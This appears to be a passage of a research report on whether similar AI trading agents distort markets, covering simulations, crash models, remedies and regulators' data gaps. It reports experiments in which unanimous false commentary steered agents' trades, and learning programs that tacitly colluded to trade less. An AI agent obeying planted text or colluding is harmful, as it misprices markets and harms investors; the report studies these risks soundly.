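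The general finding is still plausible, since Kim and colleagues found in a much larger sample that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Ross and colleagues also argue that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of similar trading, because pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike. But their test had little chance of finding such an effect, because the paper lists two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight models contain only three pairs from the same company.

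A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk floor. Suppose a better generation of models raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts σ² from 0.04 to 0.015. The floor falls from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues explain that the result depends on which change is larger, but they report the floor only for all seven models together. Their results therefore support the claim that better models trade more alike, but don't show whether this raises the floor.

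### More AI traders, more accurate prices

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market for one asset, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were AI agents, all copies of the same model within a run. The researchers replaced more and more of the random traders with AI agents and measured how far the price was from the true value on average.

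With all three models tested, the error fell steadily as AI agents' share of the market grew.

| Model | Response to the price gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Error increased with capability across the three models. It seems to have depended more on how boldly each model traded than on how well it reasoned.

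Much of the improvement follows from the experiment's design. The agents received a fair-value signal close to the truth, while the random traders ignored value. Any trader that bought below the signal and sold above it would have made the price more accurate. The experiment shows that AI agents can use a good estimate when they have one. It does not show that they can find one, or that they would improve a market that already has informed human traders.

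### When every agent reads the same false claim

Ross and colleagues also ran a test in which every agent read eight market comments each round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, and the AI agents still made prices more accurate than random traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate.

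With this false commentary, the pricing error rose as AI agents made up more of the market. When they made up all of it, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order the agents placed had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was ordinary, but with false commentary only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so.

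The worst moments came when the true value jumped from $100 to $120. An agent that trusted its signal would buy, but one that believed the commentary would conclude that the asset was worth less than $100 and sell.

This is a severe test, and several of its features exaggerate the likely effect in a real market:

- The commentary was unanimous, appeared in every round and told agents what to do. An agent that lowered its estimate was partly following instructions. Most false news gives a trader a claim to judge, and someone usually disputes it.
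- Nobody else in the market knew the true value. Suppose misled agents think an asset worth $120 is worth $90, and informed traders respond to price gaps just as strongly. If everyone is misled, the price settles at $90. If half the traders are informed, it settles at $105, and if nine in ten are, at $117.
- The researchers ran each condition only three times. The effect is too large for chance to explain easily, but the exact multiple could change with more runs.

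The experiment also changed two things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from similarity. The false comments agreed with one another, but they also directly challenged the fair-value signal, which the ordinary remarks did not. A better test would be to tell half the agents that the signal was 25% too high and the other half that it was 25% too low. For an asset worth $120, the two groups would aim for $90 and $150, and if they traded equally hard, the price would settle at $120. If the price stayed accurate in that test, the damage in the original experiment must have come from the agents sharing the same error.

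A different simulation supports the same conclusion. Wang and Saxena based their simulated traders on how three newer models had reacted to fake news, and one false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents.

### When does similarity help?

The three experiments suggest that similar agents help a market when they share a correct view of it and harm it when that view is wrong. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash kept a share at exactly its true value for 50 periods, while six copies of OLMO-Think pushed the same share to more than ten times its value. The agents simulated by Ross and colleagues improved prices or ruined them depending on what they had read. Stronger models were more often stuck at 0.50 in Galanis's hardest puzzle, and adding more of them would probably not help.

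The value of similarity then depends on how often the shared reading is wrong. Suppose a market of similar agents is usually off by $2, but off by $30 when something misleads them all, while a more varied market is always off by $8. The similar agents have the lower average error unless they are misled more than about one time in five. If large errors do disproportionate harm, squared error is a better measure, and the threshold drops to about one time in 15. The test markets show how large a shared error can be, but not how often such errors would occur in practice, because researchers created the misleading conditions on purpose.

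Some evidence suggests that AI agents are less likely than people to follow a crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. This should make information cascades less likely, but it could also make markets worse at aggregating information, since an agent that ignores other traders' actions can't learn from them.

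Agents that ignore one another can still act alike because they share a model or a news source. Economists can measure herding by comparing how many investors buy and sell the same asset, and such measures would detect similar trades whatever the cause. None of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied these measures to AI agents trading in a live market.

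## Would similar models or similar selling rules cause a crash?

A crash happens only when many investors sell at once, so similar AI agents can misprice an asset for a long time without causing one. Some economists expect AI agents to decide to sell together because they read the same data and act quickly. A simulation published in October 2026 suggests instead that automatic selling rules cause the simultaneous selling. Adding more model providers to the simulation did nothing to prevent market-wide falls. A regulator who prepares for only one of these causes could easily miss the other.

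### Run or stay

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe a crisis as a choice each investor makes after a shock, either to run, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or to stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and pays b if the financial system survives. The system collapses if the share of investors who run exceeds its resilience, θ, which each investor can only estimate.

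An investor on the borderline between running and staying has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of survival is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when

θ* = c / b

If staying costs $1 and pays $2.50, the threshold is 0.4, so a system that could survive losing 35% of its investors still collapses, because investors run when they expect too many others to run.

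In this model, AI changes the outcome in three ways. More precise information leaves the threshold where it is but makes investors agree on which side of it they are, so almost everyone runs or almost everyone stays. Shared data can make a run self-fulfilling, since a signal that all agents see tells each of them what the others are likely to do. Speed raises the threshold itself. If human investors who try to leave succeed with probability p, AI agents always succeed, and AI agents make up a share μ of investors, then

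θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all investors are human, 0.3 when half are AI agents, and 0.4 when all are AI agents. A system with a resilience of 0.25 therefore survives only in the first of these three cases.

The speed effect would occur even if the AI agents were different from one another. In this formula, slow human sellers protect the system because half of their attempts to leave fail, and faster trading by people would raise the threshold just as much. Only the shared-data effect depends on similarity. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute it partly to firms buying the same data from vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and partly to firms independently adopting whichever type of model works best.

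They expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. Firms learn to trust AI on routine decisions, for which there are many past examples, but every crisis is different, so AI may be least reliable in a crisis, when firms depend on it most. The model shows how AI could make a crisis more likely, but not by how much, because it contains no estimates of b, c, p or μ for any real market.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) expresses the worry about similarity mathematically. When many agents share a model, adding more agents cannot eliminate all of the potential loss, much like the risk floor that Ross and colleagues estimated.

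### What regulators have warned about

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* shows that the committee expected AI risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in markets. By November the committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

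In a June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly warned that reliance on a few providers and on shared models and data could worsen herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB has since settled on 12 recommended practices for financial firms, which it announced in *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*. But a firm could manage its own AI well and still hold the same positions as its rivals. In its 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund listed herding among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in markets, according to *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee.

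These are warnings about what could happen. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In June, the Bank was still working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, partly to find out what makes the agents act alike.

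### A simulation of AI wealth managers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli simulated thousands of AI agents, each managing one client's savings in cash and 20 large US stocks. In the standard version, the agents hold 5% of the market. They follow formulas and do not run on language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views to match measurements of real models. Each simulated day has five steps:

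1. **Views.** Each agent forms a view of how well each stock will do. About 29% of the variation in these views is common to all models, 31% is specific to the model provider and 40% is specific to the client. Agents also expect recent price trends to continue.
2. **Allocation.** A client's tolerance for risk fixes the normal share of stocks at between 30% and 90%, and the agent tilts the portfolio slightly towards the stocks it prefers. It updates this tilt only when the client starts a conversation. The chance of that is 10% after a day when the market doesn't move, and 40% after a move twice the usual size.
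3. **Risk check.** Half of the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts holdings when prices become more volatile. If volatility rises to twice the client's limit, the agent sells half of the stocks. Three in ten have a loss rule, which halves the holdings once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak.
4. **Execution.** The agent places the whole order the same day.
5. **Price impact.** Prices fall with the square root of the selling that the market has not yet absorbed. For a stock that typically moves 1% a day, unabsorbed sales equal to 4% of daily volume lower the price by 0.2%, and sales four times as large lower it by 0.4%.

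The lower price and higher volatility then enter the next day's risk check, which may trigger more selling. Portfolio insurance worked much the same way in 1987.

Kohli measured how far the agents themselves made the market fall over five days. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the fall exceeded 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%.

### Why shared views moved single stocks

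Making the agents' views more alike did not increase the tail loss. In a version where agents traded more boldly on their views, the tail loss was 2.05% when different providers' models had unrelated views and 1.44% when every agent used the same model.

An agent that prefers one stock to another buys the first and sells the second. If thousands of agents share that preference, the two prices can move a long way while the whole market hardly changes. When Kohli made agents trade more boldly on their views, the largest moves in individual stocks relative to the market rose from 3.27% to 4.45%. The tail loss for the whole market barely changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%.

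The selling rules, by contrast, make agents sell all their stocks at once. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that had identical views and rules but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days. The AI agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the traditional adviser's.

The lower tail loss when agents share one model comes largely from the square-root formula for price impact, so it doesn't show that sharing a model makes the market safer. Under that formula, an extra sale lowers a stock's price less when agents are already selling the stock heavily. When Kohli made price impact proportional to sales, the reduction in tail loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

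Kohli also replayed past market falls with AI agents holding 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the 20 stocks fell 8.6 percentage points more than their actual 39.7%. The 2008 fall was 1.5 points smaller because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. Selling rules therefore seem most dangerous in a fast crash, when everyone's volatility estimate rises in the same few days.

### Which remedies worked

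Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated price histories and clients as the standard version, so differences between histories could not explain the results.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No detectable change |
| Views more specific to each client | +6% |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
| A brake on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
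| Varying the settings of the selling rules | −52% |
| The brake, slower sales and varied settings together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. The brake alone limited trading on about 15% of days, but with the other two measures in place it was needed on less than 1%.

The most effective single change depends on the selling rule. If every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% and slower selling cut it by 19%. With loss rules, slower selling cut it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, so loss rules trigger sales that are less synchronized.

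Adding random noise to each agent's views backfired. At the highest noise setting, the tail loss rose by 12%, and the extra trading cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year.

A brake limits how much agents trade without turning them off. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that this would be simple, because firms' systems may depend on AI and a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks could instead commit to lending automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Agents would then have no reason to run in anticipation of a deeper fall. But this promise could also encourage firms to take more risk beforehand.

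### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The finding that shared views do not cause market-wide falls depends heavily on how far agents can act on their views. In Kohli's model, an agent's views only shift its portfolio around a normal share of stocks, while a selling rule can make it sell half its stocks. A real language-model agent might be free to sell everything, as all three models did in Wang and Saxena's test after one fake headline. For such an agent, a change of view is a decision to run, and Danielsson and Uthemann's argument applies.

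One of Kohli's tests supports this, since having more providers protected the market when one model failed but not when all the models made the same mistake. When false information made every provider's model pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2% at worst, and the fall was almost the same whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. When the false information reached only one provider's model, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

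Nobody has good data on how many AI wealth managers use volatility targets or loss rules, so the simulation's shares of one half and three in ten are guesses based on professional funds. The simulation also leaves out traders who buy at bargain prices or sell ahead of the agents, though both kinds influenced the crash of 1987.

The percentage reductions are more reliable than the size of the falls. The combined remedy cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% across 14 variations in assumptions, including proportional price impact and universal selling rules. But the tail loss itself was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, under what appear to be the same standard settings.

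### Do language models follow the crowd?

Economists define herding as ignoring your own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee tested for it by repeating a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

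In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders did best by following their own hints. In the other, the price reacted too slowly, and following the crowd was sometimes more profitable.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own hint, fast price | 46% | 61% |
| Herded, fast price | about 5% | 0% |
| Followed own hint, slow price | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, slow price | about 6% | 0% |

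"Followed own hint" means a trader would buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one. The herding figures for people are Hansen and Lee's estimates, because the original study did not report them directly.

The AI agents avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. In one slow-price session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out that the asset would be worth 30 after a bad hint, and chose to sell. That would have been right if the hint were the only evidence. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad hint, so the agent should have bought.

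After the researchers told the agents when herding was profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit in the slow-price version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the laboratory currency. In longer simulations, traders with this behavior usually brought the price to the true value faster. But in a few runs they followed misleading early hints, and the price settled near the opposite value. A firm that trains its agents to maximize profit could therefore bring back some of the herding that these general-purpose models avoided.

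*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders relied more than people did on an asset's underlying value and did not reproduce the large bubbles seen in human markets. But their strategies varied less than people's, which could be a problem if they shared a wrong estimate of value.

This evidence doesn't rule out AI agents acting alike. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate hint, so agents that followed their hints often made different trades. They acknowledge that traders' signals could become more similar if people use AI to interpret news.

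When their experiment used red for good news and green for bad news, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the signals, buying on bad news and selling on good news despite clear instructions. A measure of herding would not have detected the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake. All four models in the experiment are now old, so newer ones may avoid it too.

### Less accurate prices without a crash

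Traders can also do harm if they all trade too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, although they never communicated and nobody told them to cooperate.

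The earlier example of a contract worth 12 cents more than its price shows why this pays. Two competing traders each bought 400 shares and made $16, leaving the price 4 cents too low. If they had bought only 300 shares each, each would have made $18, but the price would have ended 6 cents too low.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two routes to this outcome. In some markets, the programs learned that aggressive trading led to retaliation, which reduced their later profits. In others, programs that happened to lose money when trading aggressively learned to avoid it, even if it would have been profitable on average. If all the programs stop trading aggressively, prices reflect less of the information they have.

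A regulator who looked only for sudden price falls would miss this. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned of collusion between AI agents as well as volatility. But the study's trading programs learned from their own profits over many rounds of trading. An AI forecaster trained beforehand and not updated on its trading results could not learn to hold back in the same way.

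### From a wrong contract price to a portfolio

How far an error in a prediction market spreads to other assets depends on how investors use its prices.

A modest forecasting error may barely change an agent's valuation of a stock, but it can cause a large trade when a fixed rule triggers the sale. Suppose a bank's shares would be worth 2% more if the Federal Reserve cut interest rates than if it did not. If a contract price overstates the chance of a cut by 10 percentage points, an agent relying on it will overvalue the shares by only 0.2%. Now suppose a customer has a rule to sell an entire bond fund when the odds of a rate rise pass 60%. If the true chance is 55% but the contract trades at 65 cents, the same 10-point error makes the customer sell the whole fund.

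Even if many customers followed the same rule, their sales might have little effect. If the sales were 4% of the fund's daily volume and the fund typically moved 1% a day, Kohli's formula would give a fall of 0.2%. Other investors could also compare the contract with interest-rate futures, a much larger market, and buy if they saw a mistake. The danger is greater for thinly traded assets and for events that no other market prices, such as a court ruling on one company's patent.

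Feedback between markets could make an error last longer. If a contract overstates the chance of a recession, portfolio agents may sell shares. AI forecasters could then take the falling share prices as evidence of a recession and buy more of the contract. Each group would treat the other's trades as independent information.

Public's customers and Franklin Templeton already use these prices, but the argument for the later steps relies on analogy. The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 shows that a shared mistake can move stocks quickly, but the mistake came from social media and television, not from a contract price. Kohli's false-information test is also relevant because a wrong price that every model reads would resemble an error common to all providers. In that test, the combined remedy reduced the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

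Real trading data would be hard to interpret because news about interest rates moves event contracts, bonds and shares at the same time. To show that an error had spread, a researcher would need to find a contract price that moved for a reason unrelated to the event, such as one trader's known mistake, followed by a matching move in another asset.

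## What can regulators see today?

To trace a wrong price back to similar AI agents, an investigator would need to know who traded, when, and how they decided. US regulators can usually find out who traded and when, but they seldom know whether a person, a simple program or a language model chose an order. The CFTC approved a rule on November 23, 2026 that will give it much more information about the people who trade event contracts, but published accounts of the rule don't mention the models those people use.

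### The exchange watches first

In a March notice, the CFTC (2026) explained that a prediction market open to the general public must register as a designated contract market, a type of exchange that the agency oversees. Kalshi and Polymarket US both operate through such exchanges. A registered exchange is the first supervisor of its own market and must monitor trading, protect its customers and avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. According to Regulatory Oversight, a legal news site, CFTC staff restated these duties in an advisory the same month, apparently in response to news stories about athletes throwing games and people trading on secret military plans.

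An exchange sees more of its own market than anyone else does. It has every order, including canceled ones, and can tell whether an order came through its app or its API. But it sees only its own market, so it can't tell whether the same agents are making the same trade on a rival exchange. It also earns fees on trading, which gives it a reason not to discourage its busiest customers.

These duties mostly concern misconduct. If 1,000 AI agents overestimate the chance of an interest-rate cut without any lying, collusion or insider trading, an exchange that noticed the pattern might have no rule to enforce.

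### Large-trader reports

Each day, exchanges send the CFTC data on every trade and the orders that led to it. The CFTC generally has to ask the exchange for data on canceled orders. Those data matter when prices move suddenly, because the main event may be that buy orders disappear, as it was in the 2010 Flash Crash.

A separate system covers large positions. Brokers and clearing members, the firms that settle trades through a clearing house, report any account whose position in a contract reaches a set size. This helps the CFTC find traders big enough to move a price by themselves. The reports used a format limited to 80 characters per record until the CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) dropped it.

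In July 2026, the CFTC proposed setting the reporting level for event contracts at 125,000 contracts, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary, *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. The aim was to leave out most small traders. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts* gives a default level of 25 contracts for the same proposal. Existing rules use 25 for futures that have no level of their own, which may explain the discrepancy.

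A position becomes reportable at 125,000 contracts, which cost $1,250 for an unlikely event priced at one cent and $112,500 for a favorite priced at 90 cents. The reports could therefore include a gambler with a modest stake on an unlikely event but omit a much richer trader who backs favorites.

The reports are also badly suited to finding many small accounts that trade alike. Suppose 1,000 customers use agents built on one model, and each agent spends $1,000 on "yes" at 50 cents. Together the customers hold 2 million contracts, 16 times the proposed level. But each customer holds only 2,000, so none would appear in the reports.

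### The audit trail for US shares

The SEC has a more complete record for shares and stock options. In 2012, after its slow investigation of the Flash Crash, it ordered the national exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build and run a single database called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers must report their data to it, and it records each order from the moment a broker receives it through every change, transfer, cancellation and trade. A code for each customer lets investigators connect orders that one person places through several brokers.

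If AI agents caused another Flash Crash, the SEC could use the Consolidated Audit Trail to work out much faster than in 2010 which accounts sold and which buyers withdrew. The audit trail wouldn't show which of those accounts relied on the same language model, and it leaves out futures and the event contracts that the CFTC regulates. The 2010 crash began in futures and spread to shares, so investigators would again need to combine two agencies' records.

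The database has been controversial because it is expensive and a hacker could learn a great deal from it. In February 2025 the SEC said that brokers no longer had to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual US customers. Regulators can still ask a broker to identify the customer behind a code. The CFTC has moved in the opposite direction on event contracts.

### The November 2026 rule

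Most event contracts legally count as swaps, a type of derivative that banks usually arrange in private. The reporting rules for swaps are a poor fit for a $1 contract that thousands of people trade on an exchange, so from 2017 CFTC staff issued no-action letters telling exchanges that staff would not recommend penalties if the exchanges reported event contracts much as they would futures. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (2026) notes that the latest relief lasts until exchanges must comply with a permanent rule.

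The November rule is that permanent replacement. It covers event contracts for which both sides put up their full stake. Gayed describes four sets of data and when exchanges must start providing them:

| Data | Who receives it, and when | Exchanges must start |
|---|---|---|
| Time, contract, quantity and price of each trade | The public, as soon as technologically practicable | 60 days after official publication |
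| Each contract's outcome, and the source that settled it | The CFTC, by noon Eastern time on the next business day | 60 days after official publication |
| Positions | The CFTC | July 26, 2027 |
| Customer information | The CFTC, by 9 a.m. each day | 12 months after official publication |

Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, gives January 29, 2027 as the first date. That is 60 days after November 30, 2026, so the customer files should start around the end of November 2027.

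The customer file contains each trader's name, home or business address, email address, phone number, occupation and employer. It also names anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10% financial interest in it. Under the July proposal, exchanges would have to keep this information for at least five years after the contract ends.

*CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* (Breen) explains why the CFTC wanted this requirement. Existing rules required exchanges to pass on information identifying a trader only if they already had it. That was less of a problem when most customers traded through brokers, which had their own reporting duties, but many prediction market customers now deal directly with the exchange. The CFTC said it needed the information to detect insider trading and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves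 to make a market look busy. It also wanted to follow traders across exchanges that list similar contracts.

An employer's name can show that someone betting on a merger works for one of the companies. It is much less useful for identifying traders who rely on the same AI agent, since they may work for different employers. The 10% rule would help if a single company paid for hundreds of accounts, each run by a copy of its agent, but it would not link customers who use the same app to trade their own money. An investment fund with 11 equal owners would also have nobody to name, because each would own about 9%.

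The files could still help indirectly. If the CFTC saw 500 customers with different employers and addresses buy the same obscure contract within a minute, it could ask what they had in common, which might be an app, a model or a news alert. Without the files, investigators might first have to find out whether the accounts belonged to 500 different people.

The settlement reports may be more useful for finding inaccurate prices. The CFTC could match outcomes with earlier prices to check how well calibrated prices are on politics, weather or company news. A large calibration gap in one subject would be a reason to look for a shared error, whoever was making it. Outside researchers could do the same with the public trade data and the results that exchanges announce. They should save copies, because the proposal required exchanges to keep the trade data online for only a year.

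The public data has no account numbers, however, so someone who sees 1,000 purchases in a minute can't tell whether they came from one trader or 1,000. The public will learn about a price move almost at once, while the CFTC will receive its customer files only once a day.

Gayed calls the customer files a surveillance mandate and expects them to favor established brokers that already collect such information. The files also put privacy at risk, because blackmailers would value a list of customers' employers, phone numbers and home addresses that could be matched with their bets. The CFTC replies that it cannot investigate insider trading well if exchanges never asked who their customers were.

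The proposal also included a question about whether similar reporting should later apply to event contracts without full collateral. Forced selling is a bigger risk in these contracts, so knowing who had borrowed, and how much, would matter more.

### Does any field show that an AI placed the order?

Gayed, Breen and Seward & Kissel describe no information that shows how a trader makes decisions, and they mention no field that marks an order as automated or names a language model. The CFTC published a technical guidebook with the rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Any marker for automated orders would probably be among the guidebook's fields, but experience in other markets suggests that such a marker would reveal little about AI.

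CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, has for years used a field called Tag 1028 on every electronic order to show whether a person entered it by hand or a program generated it. Another field identifies the person or team responsible for the program. Tag 1028 makes it possible to measure how much futures trading is automated, whereas nobody can reliably measure automation on Kalshi from its public trade data.

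The tag would misclassify some of the trades that matter most here. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability and then types in an order is trading manually, even if 10,000 other people got the same answer. An order from a fixed rule on the investing app Public is automated, but it involves no AI forecast. The tag would also be the same for a 20-year-old arbitrage program and an agent built on the latest model.

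The European Union asks for more detail. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must notify their national regulator, which can ask how their strategies work. When a firm reports a trade, it gives one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed the trade. A regulator can therefore find all the trades chosen by one of the firm's algorithms.

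Each firm makes up its own codes to identify its agents in reports. If two funds build agents on the same language model, their reports will contain unrelated codes that don't show the shared model. A model provider could also release an update that changes an agent's forecasts while the fund keeps the same code. If a customer's own agent sends an order through a broker, the broker identifies the customer in its report but doesn't need to give a code for the agent.

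India's system comes closer to a common register. Under rules for small investors that its securities regulator announced in February 2025, the exchange gives each algorithm it approves an identifier, which appears on every order from that algorithm. Regulators can therefore see in the order records when several customers use the same commercial algorithm. Companies that sell algorithms whose logic customers can't see face stricter requirements, including a research report on each algorithm. These requirements would presumably cover most language-model agents.

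Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second, a limit set by the exchanges. The rule is aimed at fast trading, so a program that waits several seconds for a language model to make each decision would never reach the limit, however many other people were using the same model. The identifier also belongs to the trading program, so two programs from different sellers can have different identifiers even if they use the same language model.

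### The US plan to inspect trading algorithms

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed going much further with Regulation AT, for "automated trading". The rule would have required some firms that connected their algorithms directly to an exchange to register with the CFTC. It would also have required firms to test their algorithms and limit the orders those algorithms could send. The most disputed part would have required firms to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, available for inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena.

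Supporters argued that regulators needed to know who the algorithmic traders were and what their programs did. Trading records alone might not explain a sudden price move, such as the one in the US government bond market in October 2014, for which investigators found no single cause. Opponents replied that source code was a firm's most valuable secret, that the government might fail to keep it safe, and that investigators could already subpoena it when they had good reason. A revised version in 2016 narrowed the registration requirement and made the commissioners approve each demand for code, but this did not satisfy the critics.

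The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles that December, by three votes to two. The principles require each exchange to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, check electronic orders against risk limits before they reach the market, and tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption. The majority thought exchanges were better placed than the government to choose the right controls and could update them faster. The dissenters thought the principles were too vague and left too much to the exchanges' judgment.

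Exchange risk limits work well against a failure like Knight Capital's, where one firm's software sends a flood of unwanted orders. They are much weaker against similar AI agents, because each agent's order can be small and sensible by itself. The duty to report disruptions has a similar gap, because a contract can stay 18 cents too high for a month without disrupting trading.

Regulation AT might not have solved this problem either. An AI agent's source code could show which news it reads, which model it uses and how much it may stake, so an inspector could count how many firms use the same model. But the code would not show why the model put the chance of a rate cut at 90%. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, and the trading firm may be unable to inspect it. Registration would also have missed most of the people now using AI agents through an app, because it applied to firms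 with direct connections and, in the later version, to those with high trading volumes.

### What the agencies have said about AI agents

FINRA made the clearest US statement on AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct a decision. It suggested that brokers record what their agents do and limit what the agents can access.

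That advice would help an investigation, because an investigator could ask a broker for its records of which model its agent used and what the agent read. But the advice covers only a firm's own systems. A broker could follow all of it without learning that three competitors' agents had bought the same shares for the same reason.

In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology to steer customers, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The rules would have made firms examine such technology more closely, but they would not have measured similarity between firms. CFTC staff took a lighter approach in a December 2024 advisory, which reminded firms that existing rules apply when they use AI.

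### Who will read the data?

The CFTC is a small agency for the markets it oversees. It had about $365 million to spend in fiscal 2025, roughly a sixth of the SEC's budget, and its staff fell from about 700 to about 550 that year, before most of the growth in event contracts. These totals don't show how many people work on surveillance. Computers do much of the routine checking, but people still have to decide which unusual patterns to investigate, and Kalshi's 15-minute Bitcoin contracts alone recently produced more than 2 million trades a day.

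The agency has few investigators, so it will probably begin with cases where it can prove that somebody broke the law, such as an employee betting on their own company's announcement. If a thousand customers' agents all made the same honest mistake, the agency would have no such violation to prove, and finding those customers would take more work.

### What a public blockchain shows

Polymarket's international exchange is outside the November rule, but the public can see more about its individual trades than about Kalshi's. The exchange settles its trades on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can look up the time, price and size of each trade and the wallets on both sides. Researchers can follow a wallet for years, see where its money came from, calculate its profits and check whether it tends to trade at the same time as others.

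Before the 2024 US presidential election, observers noticed that several Polymarket accounts were betting heavily on Donald Trump in similar ways. Blockchain records suggested that the accounts were linked, but observers could not confirm this until Polymarket said that a single French trader controlled them.

Unconnected people may run AI agents that rely on the same model. Their wallets would have separate sources of money but could still buy the same contracts within minutes of one another. A researcher could detect this pattern but would have trouble telling whether it came from a shared model or a shared news source. A wallet that trades at all hours probably belongs to a program, though it could be a simple one that doesn't use an AI model.

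The blockchain also leaves out orders that never led to a trade. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own computers and records only the resulting trades on the blockchain, so the public record can't show buyers withdrawing their orders just before a price falls. Researchers would have to record the order book themselves as it changed.

The available records compare as follows:

| Data source | What it identifies | What it misses |
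|---|---|---|
| An exchange's own records | Every order and customer on that exchange | Trading elsewhere, and usually the model |
| CFTC large-trader reports | Accounts with large positions | Many small accounts trading alike |
| Consolidated audit trail | Orders for US shares and stock options, with a code for each customer | Futures, CFTC-regulated event contracts and the model |
| Public trade data under the November rule | Time, contract, quantity and price | Who traded |
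| Customer files under the November rule | Name, contact details, job, employer and holders of 10% interests | How the customer decides |
| CME's Tag 1028 | Whether an order was manual or automated | The type of program, and people who follow AI advice |
| EU algorithm codes | Which of a firm's algorithms chose a trade | Models that several firms share |
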